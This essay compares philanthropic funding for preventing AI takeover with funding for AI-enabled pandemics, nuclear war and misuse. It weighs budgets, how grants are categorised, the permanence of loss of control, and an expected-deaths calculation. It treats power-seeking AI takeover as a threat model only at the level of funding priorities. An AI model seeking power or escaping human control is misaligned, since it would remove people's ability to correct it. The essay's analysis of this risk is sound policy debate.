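The 2023 contest essay was addressed to Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Its writers thought the funder was focusing mainly on misaligned AI that seeks power, and urged it to broaden its priorities because they considered other AI catastrophes about as likely to ruin humanity's future. They thought Open Philanthropy was well placed to work on AI-enabled pandemics and nuclear war because it already made grants in both AI and biosecurity. They suggested changes to nuclear policy, stricter rules on using AI in research that could help make weapons, and stronger international agreements on biological weapons.

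However, two risks of equal size don't need equal budgets. The essay doesn't estimate how far either risk would fall with more funding, so its numbers are a reason to look for good projects outside loss of control, but not to move a particular sum.

An "AI safety" budget can also be a misleading guide to what a funder neglects. A grant for DNA screening might appear under biosecurity, and a project on reliable refusals could count as either misuse or alignment. We therefore can't use the $1.8 billion that donors expect to spend on AI safety in 2026 to work out how much money goes toward preventing each cause of death. A useful breakdown would include individual grants from both AI and biosecurity, and count mixed projects separately.

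People who give priority to takeover can accept every estimate of deaths from other causes and still disagree with the essay, mainly because a takeover could be permanent. After a war or an epidemic, the survivors can usually rebuild and learn from what went wrong, but after a takeover, humans might never again be able to correct a mistake. Redwood Research's argument that the share of people killed doesn't much change what one should do rests on this loss of control. The risk of losing control permanently is a good reason to fund alignment research, but it isn't based on deaths. A donor can act on it anyway, whereas a government that relies on the value of a statistical life would need some other way to value keeping humans in control.

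Another reason is that others may pay for the rest. Health ministries have a reason to buy vaccines, and power companies lose money in a blackout, while fewer organizations have an immediate reason to pay for alignment research. This argument does address where the next dollar should go, and it would work even for someone who counts only deaths, if a takeover would kill enough people. But it's easy to overstate. Shulman and Thornley argue that many pandemic defenses would be worth far more than they cost, and governments still haven't paid for them.

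Preventing takeover could also deserve priority based on deaths alone, even if most people would survive one. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a takeover over ten years, and it would kill a tenth of humanity. Lowering that chance by a thousandth, from 5% to 4.995%, would prevent 40,000 expected deaths. That is more than all the deaths in the low estimate for misuse, war and accidents, and about 6% of the 700,000 in the high estimate. If a takeover would kill only one person in a thousand, the same reduction would prevent 400 deaths, or about 0.06% of the high estimate. A funder choosing between alignment research and DNA screening would still need to know how much it costs to prevent deaths through each.
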